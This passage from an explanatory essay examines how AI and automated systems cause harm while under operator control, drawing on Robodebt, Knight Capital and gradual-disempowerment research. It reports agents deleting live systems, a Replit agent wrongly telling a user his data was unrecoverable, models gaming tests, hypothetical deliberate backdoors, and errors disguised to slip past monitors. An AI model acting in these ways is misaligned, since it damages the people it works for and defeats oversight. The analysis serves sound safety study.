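The government was slow to correct the scheme, even though its lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might conflict with the law. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and the department paused the scheme in January 2017. That April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. It ran until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that parts of the averaging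 were unlawful. The government then canceled the debts and refunded the money, and in June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The last payments are currently projected for July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

Robodebt is a less innocent example than the bottle factory. In 2021 the Federal Court saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe in "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" rather than a conspiracy. Documents that emerged later made that explanation harder to believe. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated. So people's concealment was part of what went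 wrong, and the program made the harm faster and more widespread.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch benefits case, the software did use machine learning. From 2013, the tax authority looked for errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims using a model that had learned from past claims to give each new one a risk score. An official then checked the claims with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. The official wasn't told why a claim had scored high, so he had little basis for questioning the score, which could itself make an ordinary family look suspicious.

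The model was only one cause of the harm. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agencies, sometimes after a tip about the agency. It applied the law so strictly that it could demand back a full year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, from parents who had made a small mistake or lost a receipt. A fairer model would have sent different families into the same harsh process. People chose the repayment rule, and the courts upheld it until 2019.

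Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes. The Dutch national ombudsman criticized the authority in 2017, but a parliamentary committee didn't report on the affair until December 2020. The Dutch government resigned the next month. Bill Shorten (2021), an Australian opposition politician, contrasted this with Robodebt, complaining that no minister had been punished for it. The Dutch state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and was still processing claims in 2025.

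### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more money in 45 minutes than most companies make in a year. It had begun using new software that day for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. Its engineers had failed to install the software on one of eight servers, and incoming orders activated old code there. According to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the system that sent out Knight's orders could no longer detect when they had been filled, so it kept sending them. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent more than four million to the market. This system, too, was simple automation.

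Knight had full authority over the system and a strong reason to stop it. But the staff didn't know where the fault was, and they made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the legal case, explains that the firm's risk monitor wasn't linked to order entry, so trading didn't stop automatically when Knight exceeded its financial limits. Knight lost $460 million. Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and a rival bought it the following year.

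The American market regulator, the SEC (2013), faulted Knight for inadequate safeguards, and the firm paid $12 million to settle the charges. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advises other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Such a control can work without identifying the fault, as long as it detects that the broker is buying far more than it should.

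### Agents using the access they have

An AI agent may carry out a sensible instruction in a destructive way. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business let the company's programming agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. People familiar with the incident told the *Financial Times* that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon disputed this account of the cause. It said that the incident affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region of mainland China. It blamed human error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Amazon is right that someone should have restricted the access. But an agent, unlike an ordinary tool, chooses its own steps, and may choose one that the engineer never thought to forbid.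 On both accounts, Kiro caused the damage using permissions that people had given it.

A case from July 2025 is less clear-cut. The software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent made by Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to change nothing, so it broke an instruction, as did some of the agents that crossed their limits in 2026. But its permissions already covered the live database, so it didn't have to break into anything. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company moved to separate test databases from live ones.

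### Faulty aims in authorized work

With a trained model, the fault may also lie in the goal the model has learned. Developers can't write that goal out line by line, so they reward certain outputs, and the model may learn a goal that merely coincided with the reward. For example, a programming model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write code that passes those tests but fails elsewhere.

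Suppose a company asks such a model to write its payroll software. The model opens only the files it is supposed to and delivers the program on time. The program passes its tests and the company installs it. Months later, the program underpays everyone who changed jobs mid-month. A model that has learned to please people can do similar damage when it gives advice, for instance by telling a shopkeeper that his plan to borrow heavily and expand is sound.

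A more capable model with aims opposed to its operator's could deliberately leave a weakness in the code for somebody to exploit later. Restricting its access wouldn't prevent this, because writing the code is its job. Switching the model off wouldn't help much either, because the company would still be running the code. Someone has to check the code, which takes up part of the time the model was supposed to save.

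### When stopping the machine is enough

People did eventually stop all these systems, as a defender of rlsj would expect. Once the Australian government decided to end Robodebt, it could work out who had paid and return the money, because the records survived. The power to stop a machine is a good safeguard when harm builds up slowly and people can see it and undo it.

Robodebt met these conditions better than the other cases, but still ran for almost three years after public criticism became heavy. The recipients could see the harm most clearly but had no power to stop it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear way to have those decisions reviewed, publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and considering a body with the power to audit such systems. These measures would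 make harm visible to people outside the department, who have less reason to hide it.

Refunds could correct the debts, but some of the harm was irreversible. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* cites the inquiry's finding that the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

### What could make such an error catastrophic

Speed is the most obvious danger. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to respond, and some of what they did made the fault worse. Chin and colleagues include late information and too little time to react among the ways of losing control. Each makes the other worse, because a delay that would be harmless in a slow process can use up all the time available in a fast one. Still, Knight's loss was limited, since a firm can't lose much more money than it can raise.

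Irreversible harm has no such remedy. Wiener's worst example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice even "national survival". It would have followed its instructions throughout, and nobody could try again with better ones.

The same fault can also appear in many places at once. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. For example, if 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail in a typical year and almost never more than 25, so their neighbors can take the patients. If all 1,000 use one model with a 1% chance of failing everywhere, the average is still ten a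 year. But in most years no hospital fails, and about once a century they all fail together and cannot take each other's patients.

An ordinary software fault came close to this in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and airlines canceled flights for days.

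Even a failure on that scale is far from the end of civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone arguing that AI will cause extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and this is harder to explain if the system is obedient, because it doesn't work against the people repairing the damage. The most plausible exceptions are systems that control weapons, where the first mistake may be irreversible, and systems that run services such as power and communications, which people need to repair everything else. Operators can reduce the danger to these services by introducing changes in a few places first, using more than one supplier and keeping a way to run the service without the model.

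## How humans can lose influence while every AI obeys

Keeping a way to run a business without AI costs money every year, so a company that does this has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Competition can therefore push many operators to give up a safeguard that each of them would like to keep. People in general can then lose influence over what all the systems do together, even though each operator can still direct, correct and stop its own system.

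*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government in this way, through small improvements in AI and without a sudden takeover. According to the paper, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, going to court or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. If AI does the work, institutions no longer need people. Deliberate control weakens too, since a threat to strike or stop buying works only on someone who needs the workers or customers.

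### What institutions need from people

Employers need workers, and the wages they pay become spending, which steers production toward things people want, such as food and housing. If AI replaces most workers, less income reaches people as wages and their purchases steer less of what the economy makes. Companies run largely by AI would buy more from one another, including chips, electricity and land for data centers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence, in which people may still grow richer, from an absolute one, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a very wealthy economy. (Who receives the gains from automation is a separate question.)

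Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. In February 1918, during a war that relied on conscripts and on women in munitions factories, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. Historians disagree about how much the war contributed, but it was hard to deny a vote to men who were fighting in the trenches. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Citizens could then lose influence without anyone planning a coup, because officials would have fewer reasons to worry about what the public thinks.

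People have had to create culture and pass it on, so customs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI can now write songs and articles, recommend them, and discuss them with the audience. Ideas could then spread because they exploit human weaknesses or suit the companies running the systems, even if they do people no good. A chatbot that keeps a lonely man talking until 3 a.m. may be following its operator's instructions.

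Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. Imagine a company that has replaced most of its staff and pays for a campaign against a tax on automation. AI-written articles make the tax look backward. The legislature now depends more on taxes from the company than on taxes from its former workers, so it drops the proposal, and the company replaces more people. The laid-off workers also have less money to give to a union or political party that might have fought back.

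Kulveit and colleagues base this argument on incentives and haven't measured such a decline. The argument is most convincing where institutions no longer need people, which depends on how much work AI can take over.

### When an owner can't afford to switch off

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how dependence on AI could become hard to reverse. Once some companies use AI to run their operations, business moves faster than people can follow, so other companies need AI to keep up. Staff lose the skills to take over again. Eventually, turning off the AI systems would be possible but ruinous, like turning off the power grid.

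Suppose a woman owns a company that distributes plumbing parts. It makes a profit of $400,000 a year.

1. *Purchasing.* Her rivals let AI agents order their stock, and the agents find cheaper suppliers. She starts using one too. Her buyers still check its orders, and going back to the old method would cost her $150,000 a year.
2. *Pricing.* The rivals' systems begin to change prices every few minutes. Her sales manager changes them weekly and loses customers, so she lets AI set prices within limits she chooses. Undoing both changes would now cost $300,000 a year, which she could just afford.
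3. *Management.* Orders and prices change too fast for her managers to coordinate, so AI takes over budgets, schedules and the choice of suppliers. Her rivals have laid off their buyers and most of their managers and cut their prices, and she does the same. Going back would cost $1.2 million a year, three times her profit.
4. *Everyone else adapts.* Suppliers close their telephone order desks and sell only through software. Her former buyers find other work. Going back becomes more expensive even though she has changed nothing.
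5. *She objects to a decision.* The AI proposes dropping a local foundry that employs hundreds of people in her town. She can overrule it with one sentence, but the foundry's parts would cost her $500,000 a year more than her rivals pay for imports.

She passes the critical point at the third step. After that, she can still switch the system off, but she will go bankrupt if she does. Her rivals have passed the same point for the same reason. None of them has money to spare, because competition has forced them to pass their savings on to customers as lower prices. The foundry closes, although none of the owners wanted it to and every AI did as it was told. These systems are the clerks and low-level managers that rlsj proposed.

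Cheap imports were closing foundries long before AI, and customers do benefit from the lower prices. But AI also removes the people who could have run the business another way. Hendrycks and colleagues may be too quick to call such entanglement irreversible. In the spring of 2020, governments shut down large parts of their economies within weeks, at enormous cost, so a society can afford things that would bankrupt a single company. But the shops and factories could reopen because their staff still knew how to do their jobs.

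### Military command

Armies face similar pressure, with more at stake than companies. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the idea of gradual disempowerment to the military in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Military leaders will tend to choose AI over human operators if it is faster and perhaps cheaper, and refusing it may look irresponsible. As AI takes over more of the work, operations become too fast and complicated for officers to supervise properly. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a country could not then remove AI from its forces without leaving itself outmatched.

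Fujimoto and Benz illustrate what an army might lose with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In September 1983, Petrov was on duty when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Procedure required him to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles. If two rival armies each shorten their response to a few seconds because the other has done so, nobody in Petrov's position will have time to doubt a warning as he did.

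Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine how this could end in war. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations program "red lines" into their drone fleets. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones counterattack automatically and cross another line. The leaders would like to stop, but stopping is difficult and makes them look weak. The story shows how machines that carry out their orders could fight a war that neither government would have chosen. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it to show a possibility, so it isn't evidence that such a war is likely.

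Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might insist that its *enemies* keep humans in command, since a hostile officer may be less dangerous than a fully autonomous system without compassion. Compliance would be difficult to check. Cold War inspectors learned to distinguish two identical-looking Soviet missiles by measuring the neutrons they gave off, but no comparable instrument exists for software. Commanders also have reasons to limit autonomy, because a weapon that acts too quickly for them to direct may kill their own troops or start a war by accident. These risks should slow the move to autonomous control, especially of nuclear weapons, but may not stop it if commanders fear the enemy's speed more.

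### How much leverage people have

Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* to examine what happens when people are no longer needed. The model has two sides, humans and an AI population with its own goals. Mohseni notes that if AI remains an obedient tool, the people who control it take the AI population's place in the model, and everyone else is on the other side.

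Let *θ* be the fraction of full output that the controllers could produce without anyone else's help. If they don't care about other people, they will give up at most 1 − *θ* of all resources to keep those people's cooperation, because that is all the cooperation is worth to them. Let *x* be the share of resources that everyone else needs to be as well off as before AI. Mohseni's calculations use *x* = 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times more productive AI has made resources in human hands. If AI has made them four times as productive, everyone else needs a quarter of all resources.

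If the controllers can produce 60% of full output alone, they would give up as much as 40% to keep people working. That is more than the 25% everyone else needs to be as well off as before, so a deal that leaves them no worse off is possible. If the controllers can produce 80% alone, they will give up at most 20%, which is too little. Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it, because the controllers may have more bargaining power. And if the controllers need nurses but can choose among several identical groups of them, the groups have to undercut one another unless they bargain together.

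People also have leverage from the damage they can do if bargaining fails. If they can make the controllers lose the equivalent of 10% of full output, the most the controllers will give up rises from 20% to 30%, and a good deal is possible again. But if output then grows tenfold and the damage people can do stays the same, that damage equals only 1% of full output.

Mohseni assumes, without claiming to have shown, that AI needs people less as it becomes more capable. The result also changes if the controllers care enough about other people to share anyway. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for the period when AI still depends on people. It models humans and AI as two populations and finds that a shrinking human population also weakens AI, which keeps AI from driving human numbers to zero. This finding covers only survival, which is a much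 lower standard than staying as well off as before.

### Owners, voters and regulators

*Gradual Disempowerment* may underrate the power people have under the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, states this objection: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Pensioners are good evidence for it, since most neither work nor serve in the army, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Legislators could also help the plumbing distributor by requiring every company in her trade to keep human buyers. Her rivals' costs would rise along with hers, so obeying the law would not put her at a disadvantage.

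Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and many are autocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is. Norway is only a partial test, because Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

Pensioners' votes count because a government has to fear that judges, police and officials would refuse to go along with it if it ignored an election. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, laws protect them only if whoever enforces the laws wants to. If obedient AI enforces the laws, that protection depends heavily on who gives the AI orders. Laws made while governments still need people are therefore the most likely to last, particularly if several independent bodies can enforce them.

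An official can also keep the legal right to decide but stop using it, as when a minister signs documents without reading them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines a system that can only give advice, and concludes that it gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before launch might show that no single answer could do much harm, but it would miss the trust that builds up over many good answers.

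### Using AI to coordinate

AI could help people escape these traps. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates to represent people's interests, and tools to help people bargain. The plumbing distributors might use such tools to negotiate an agreement to keep their human buyers, and to find out within a day if one of them broke it. Many useful agreements fail because they cost too much to negotiate and monitor, so this could be a large benefit.

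*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why an agreement might still fail. Suppose ten companies can each replace one worker with AI and save $30,000 a year. Each laid-off worker then spends $40,000 less a year, and the loss is spread evenly across the ten companies. For simplicity, this example counts lost sales as lost profit. A company that acts alone saves $30,000 and loses $4,000, so it gains $26,000. If all ten do it, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000, so each is $10,000 worse off. A company that held back while the other nine went ahead would lose $36,000. Whatever the others do, each company does better by automating, so all ten automate and end up poorer.

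The paper concludes that no voluntary agreement among the companies would hold, and that only a tax on automation would change their incentives. Its model is very simple, with one industry of identical companies in a single period, and the paper acknowledges that layoffs haven't yet reached the scale and speed it describes. More generally, AI can reveal who broke an agreement, but someone still has to punish them. A government can do that within its own country if voters or officials want it to, but there may be nobody with the power to enforce an agreement between rival countries.

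### Earlier machines and organized resistance

Machines have replaced human labor for two centuries, during which most people in industrial countries gained political influence. When tractors replaced farm workers, the workers or their children found jobs in factories and offices that needed them just as much. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines because it could replace human thinking in almost every field, including the new jobs that people would otherwise move into. Mohseni points to horses and mules, whose numbers in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

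Horses couldn't vote, own land or learn to operate the machines that replaced them, so the comparison only shows what may happen to those who have nothing but their labor to offer. It also applies to people only if AI takes over new kinds of work as fast as they appear. If it doesn't, past automation is a good guide and the worry about disempowerment is much weaker.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, as if people would do nothing as their influence disappeared. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 over issues that included AI. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may organize better than earlier workers did. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European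 Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party keeps a tight hold on China's economy.

This is a good reason to doubt that the whole world will slide smoothly into disempowerment, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their influence. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts, and Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. He also imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and who would defend it against the protesters. Resistance probably works best early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

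### Whether anything has escaped

If control means operator control, the plumbing distributor's AI has not escaped it. The AI stays within its limits, and she can shut it down whenever she likes. The risk of bankruptcy deters her, but the AI does nothing to stop her. This definition is less reassuring for a hospital or a power grid that can no longer run without AI. If shutting the AI down would kill people, the operator still has control by definition, but that control protects nobody.

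People may have lost social control even though every AI still obeys its operator. The distributor controls her orders and prices but not whether the foundry survives, and the townspeople control none of these. Social control also doesn't always require operator control. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

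A large-scale loss of social control would be another counterexample to rlsj's claim that only an escaped AI is dangerous, though a less certain one than Robodebt because it is still mostly a forecast. The loss may also be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence *and* have no realistic way to get it back, and they point out that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to this. The plumbing distributors could still recover if a law made them all rehire at once and someone remembered how to do the buying.

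## Why more useful AI is harder to keep under control

The plumbing distributor gave up control in steps because each step saved her money. She could have stopped at an adviser, a system that recommends orders and lets her buyers place them. An adviser is the simplest test of rlsj's question of whether people must risk losing control to get the usefulness they want.

### An AI that only answers questions

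Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an *oracle*. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle far more intelligent than people. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

An AI oracle's answer has no effect until someone acts on it. If the oracle names the right drug for a patient, she gets no better until her doctor prescribes it. The doctor can protect her from bad advice only if he can tell it from good advice, and checking each answer takes time. If he saves that time by prescribing whatever the oracle recommends, the oracle is in effect treating the patient.

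A capable oracle might also choose its answers for their effect on the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rorke argue in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that most oracles would have a motive to do this. Suppose engineers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts and ask it whether a bank will fail this month. A prediction of failure may frighten customers into withdrawing their money, so the oracle could earn its reward by causing the failure it predicted.

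Armstrong and O'Rorke propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which avoids the problem by hiding some answers, chosen at random, from everyone. An automatic system later compares these hidden answers with what happened, and the oracle earns rewards only for them. Since nobody reads the answers that earn rewards, the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. Their other design lets the oracle choose only from a short list of answers, which leaves little room for manipulation.

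Both designs make the oracle less useful. The first predicts what will happen if nobody reads the prediction, so it can't tell the bank's managers what will happen if they follow its advice. The second can't suggest anything that isn't on the list. Owners may not accept these limits for long. The AI safety FAQ entry *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?* points out that an oracle's code may be easy to turn into an agent's, and that the restricted version may be unable to compete.

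### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces this part of his critique, includes his example of a tool. Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, but it only displays them and has no goal to achieve in the world. Karnofsky thought much more capable AI could work the same way, so developers didn't need to build dangerous agents to get the benefits of intelligence.

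A tool AI, which proposes actions and leaves the decision to a person, works for maps because a driver has time to look at the route before setting off. A driverless taxi can't wait for approval before it brakes. The writer Gwern Branwen argued more generally in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outperform tools for two reasons. First, a tool has to wait for a person, who costs money and may be slower than the machine and no better at the decision. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to collect, try something and learn from the result. A programming agent that runs its own code and reads the error messages can fix faults that a tool could only guess at.

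Google's data centers are an example of the economic pressure. From 2016, an AI system built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind recommended cooling settings, which staff reviewed and applied by hand. The staff found that this took too much effort, so by 2018 Google had let the system control the cooling directly, without human approval of each step. This allowed smaller and more frequent adjustments. But the operators set limits on the system and could take over at any time.

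Branwen's second reason is also compatible with a good deal of control. A programming agent can run its tests on an isolated computer and still learn from them, although such isolation failed in some of the incidents of 2026. His argument is weakest for rare, important decisions. A hospital choosing where to build a new wing has time for people to study the plan for a month, and would gain little from an AI that started construction without waiting for approval.

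### Two standards of usefulness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky criticized, thinks AI would have to do much more to be useful. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he assumes that soon after one developer can build AGI, others will be able to as well, and that one of them will build a system that kills everyone. A safe AI would have to help its owners prevent this by performing what he calls a *pivotal act*. Yudkowsky argues that any AI capable of a pivotal act would be dangerous. He doesn't think human checking solves the problem, because people couldn't verify such a powerful plan before carrying it out.

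Yudkowsky supports this partly by saying that nobody has managed to name a weak act that would be enough. That is some evidence, but he is looking for a single decisive act. Many smaller contributions, such as more secure software and better ways to monitor a treaty, might together achieve the same thing, and people could check each one separately.

An employer's standard is far lower. A company that buys an AI clerk wants it to process invoices for less than a human would cost, not to stop other people from building dangerous machines. The clerk could therefore be weak enough to control and still well worth buying. Even if Yudkowsky's argument is correct, it doesn't show that rlsj's workers would be useless or dangerous. It does mean that they wouldn't protect anyone from a stronger AI that somebody else builds.

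### When checking pays

Even an employer with modest needs has to decide how much of the AI's work to check. The following model illustrates the decision with invented figures. Let *p* be the share of tasks the AI gets wrong, *q* the share of those errors that a check catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. On average, a check saves *p* × *q* × *L*, so checking pays when

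*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an AI clerk gets 1% of invoices wrong, a human checker catches 80% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs the company $1,000. Each check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $8, so checking every invoice saves money only if a check costs less than $8.

Now the supplier improves the AI and halves its error rate. Each check now saves only $4 on average but costs $5, so the company stops checking. The old clerk got ten of every 1,000 invoices wrong and the checker caught eight, so two errors got through. The new clerk gets five wrong, and all five get through. The company's costs for 1,000 invoices have fallen from $7,000 to $5,000, but a more reliable AI has led to more uncaught errors.

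People also tend to get worse at finding errors as the errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If *q* falls along with *p*, checking loses value even faster.

The risk of a rare disaster makes checking more valuable. Suppose each invoice also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 million loss, perhaps because a forged invoice could trick the clerk into letting an intruder into a payment system that thousands of companies share. If a check would catch 80% of these cases, it saves another $80 on average. A company that had to pay for the whole disaster would check every invoice, even at $20 each. If other people would bear the loss, the company still counts only the $4 and doesn't check.

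Making the company liable helps only up to a point. A company worth $10 million can't pay more than that, so to its owners the extra protection is worth $8 at most. They may not know the danger exists, because at 1,000 invoices a day they would wait almost three years, on average, for the first such case.

### Evidence that checking is a bottleneck

A *bottleneck task* limits total output because other tasks can't substitute for it. Programming is a good place to see whether checking has become a bottleneck, because companies record who wrote and who reviewed each change to their code. Programmers submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the product.

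*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The study compared each developer's pull requests before and after that developer began using AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI.

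The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became more superficial. Reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests before the announcement and about 21% by the end.

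The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. One reassuring explanation, under the delegation model, is that the company dropped checks that weren't catching much. But the reversal rate doesn't capture security flaws that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in five years, so the damage may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues say their figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out hidden problems. They studied one company that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what its developers could spend on it, so other companies may see smaller gains.

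The evidence from public code is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few heavy users account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was already lower in early 2024, at about 50%, before programmers had such agents.

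In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, which is not necessarily worse oversight.

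*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and data grow, while verifying the result still depends on human time and experience. It models the cost of verification as *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the verifier's pay, *t* is the time until an error would show, and *S* is the verifier's experience. A programmer learns within moments that code won't run, but an investor may wait years to learn that he backed the wrong company. Experienced people can foresee problems sooner, but they charge more.

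In this theory, tasks are dangerous when they are cheap to automate but expensive to verify. Companies will be tempted to automate them anyway, keeping the savings and leaving other people with much of the risk, as in the invoice example. Catalini and colleagues also expect good verifiers to become scarcer, because people gain experience by doing the junior work that AI takes over. They warn that having one AI check another can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

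This argument is theoretical, and its assumption that checking will stay expensive is open to dispute. For example, a computer can quickly check a formal mathematical proof that took years to find. Catalini and colleagues handle such cases by counting any check that can be reduced to a measurement as work that AI can do. The remaining checks are therefore slow and costly almost by definition, but this leaves open how many there will be.

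### The argument against fully autonomous agents

If checking can't keep up, one response is to limit what the AI can do. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of agent according to how much the model decides. A company that handles customer complaints could use any of them:

1. The model summarizes a complaint, and ordinary software does the rest.
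2. It decides whether the complaint goes to refunds or repairs.
3. It chooses an action and the details, such as a refund of $40.
4. It decides which steps to take, in what order, and when the case is finished.
5. It writes new programs and runs them.

At the first four levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can protect customer records by leaving out any function that sends data to outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can write the missing function, so this protection fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks also increase across the earlier levels, because early mistakes spread through later steps, the agent needs access to more private information, and people who have seen it succeed trust it too much. They acknowledge that autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer systems that leave people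 some control.

The argument about missing functions is good, but their definition of full autonomy is hard to apply. In one place they define it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which excludes an agent confined to an isolated computer, however much code it writes, as long as the confinement holds. But their table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. That makes every programming agent that tests its own work fully autonomous, and He and colleagues' company clearly benefited from such tools.

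The paper's levels of autonomy also don't account for how much harm a system could do. A system at the second level that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance could kill more people than one at the fifth level that redesigns a bakery's website. The paper bases its conclusions on a review of products and earlier writing, and doesn't compare how often agents at different levels cause accidents. It therefore makes a stronger case for caution about adding autonomy to a given job than for setting the same limit on autonomy for every job.

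In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of autonomy. First-level systems pursue objectives that people set, second-level systems also adapt to changes around them, and third-level systems can develop their own objectives. They oppose third-level AI without responsible human oversight. An AI clerk that writes code to process invoices would cross Mitchell and colleagues' line but not this one, since its employer still sets its objectives. But Adewumi and colleagues also consider second-level weapons without oversight dangerous enough to threaten humanity, so in practice they too judge danger by more than a system's level.

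### The argument that control makes AI more useful

Safety features can make a technology more useful. People were reluctant to ride in elevators until Elisha Otis showed in the 1850s that his safety brake would stop the elevator if the rope broke. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case about AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect the market to favor controllable systems, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying, and they want regulation to strengthen this incentive.

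They agree that having a person approve every action usually fails. It takes away most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. But operators can instead audit a system before and during use, monitor it and step in when it behaves oddly, limit its access to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Google's cooling system worked roughly this way, acting alone within fixed limits.

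Monitoring can also make checking worthwhile again for the company that stopped checking its invoices. Suppose software flags a tenth of the invoices, such as those with new bank details, and this tenth contains 70% of the errors. With the improved AI, 3.5% of the flagged invoices are wrong, so each $5 check saves $28 on average. Out of 1,000 invoices, the company checks 100 and lets about two errors through, almost the same result as when it checked all 1,000 of the old clerk's. This depends on knowing what errors tend to look like, and an AI that made deliberate errors could make them look ordinary.

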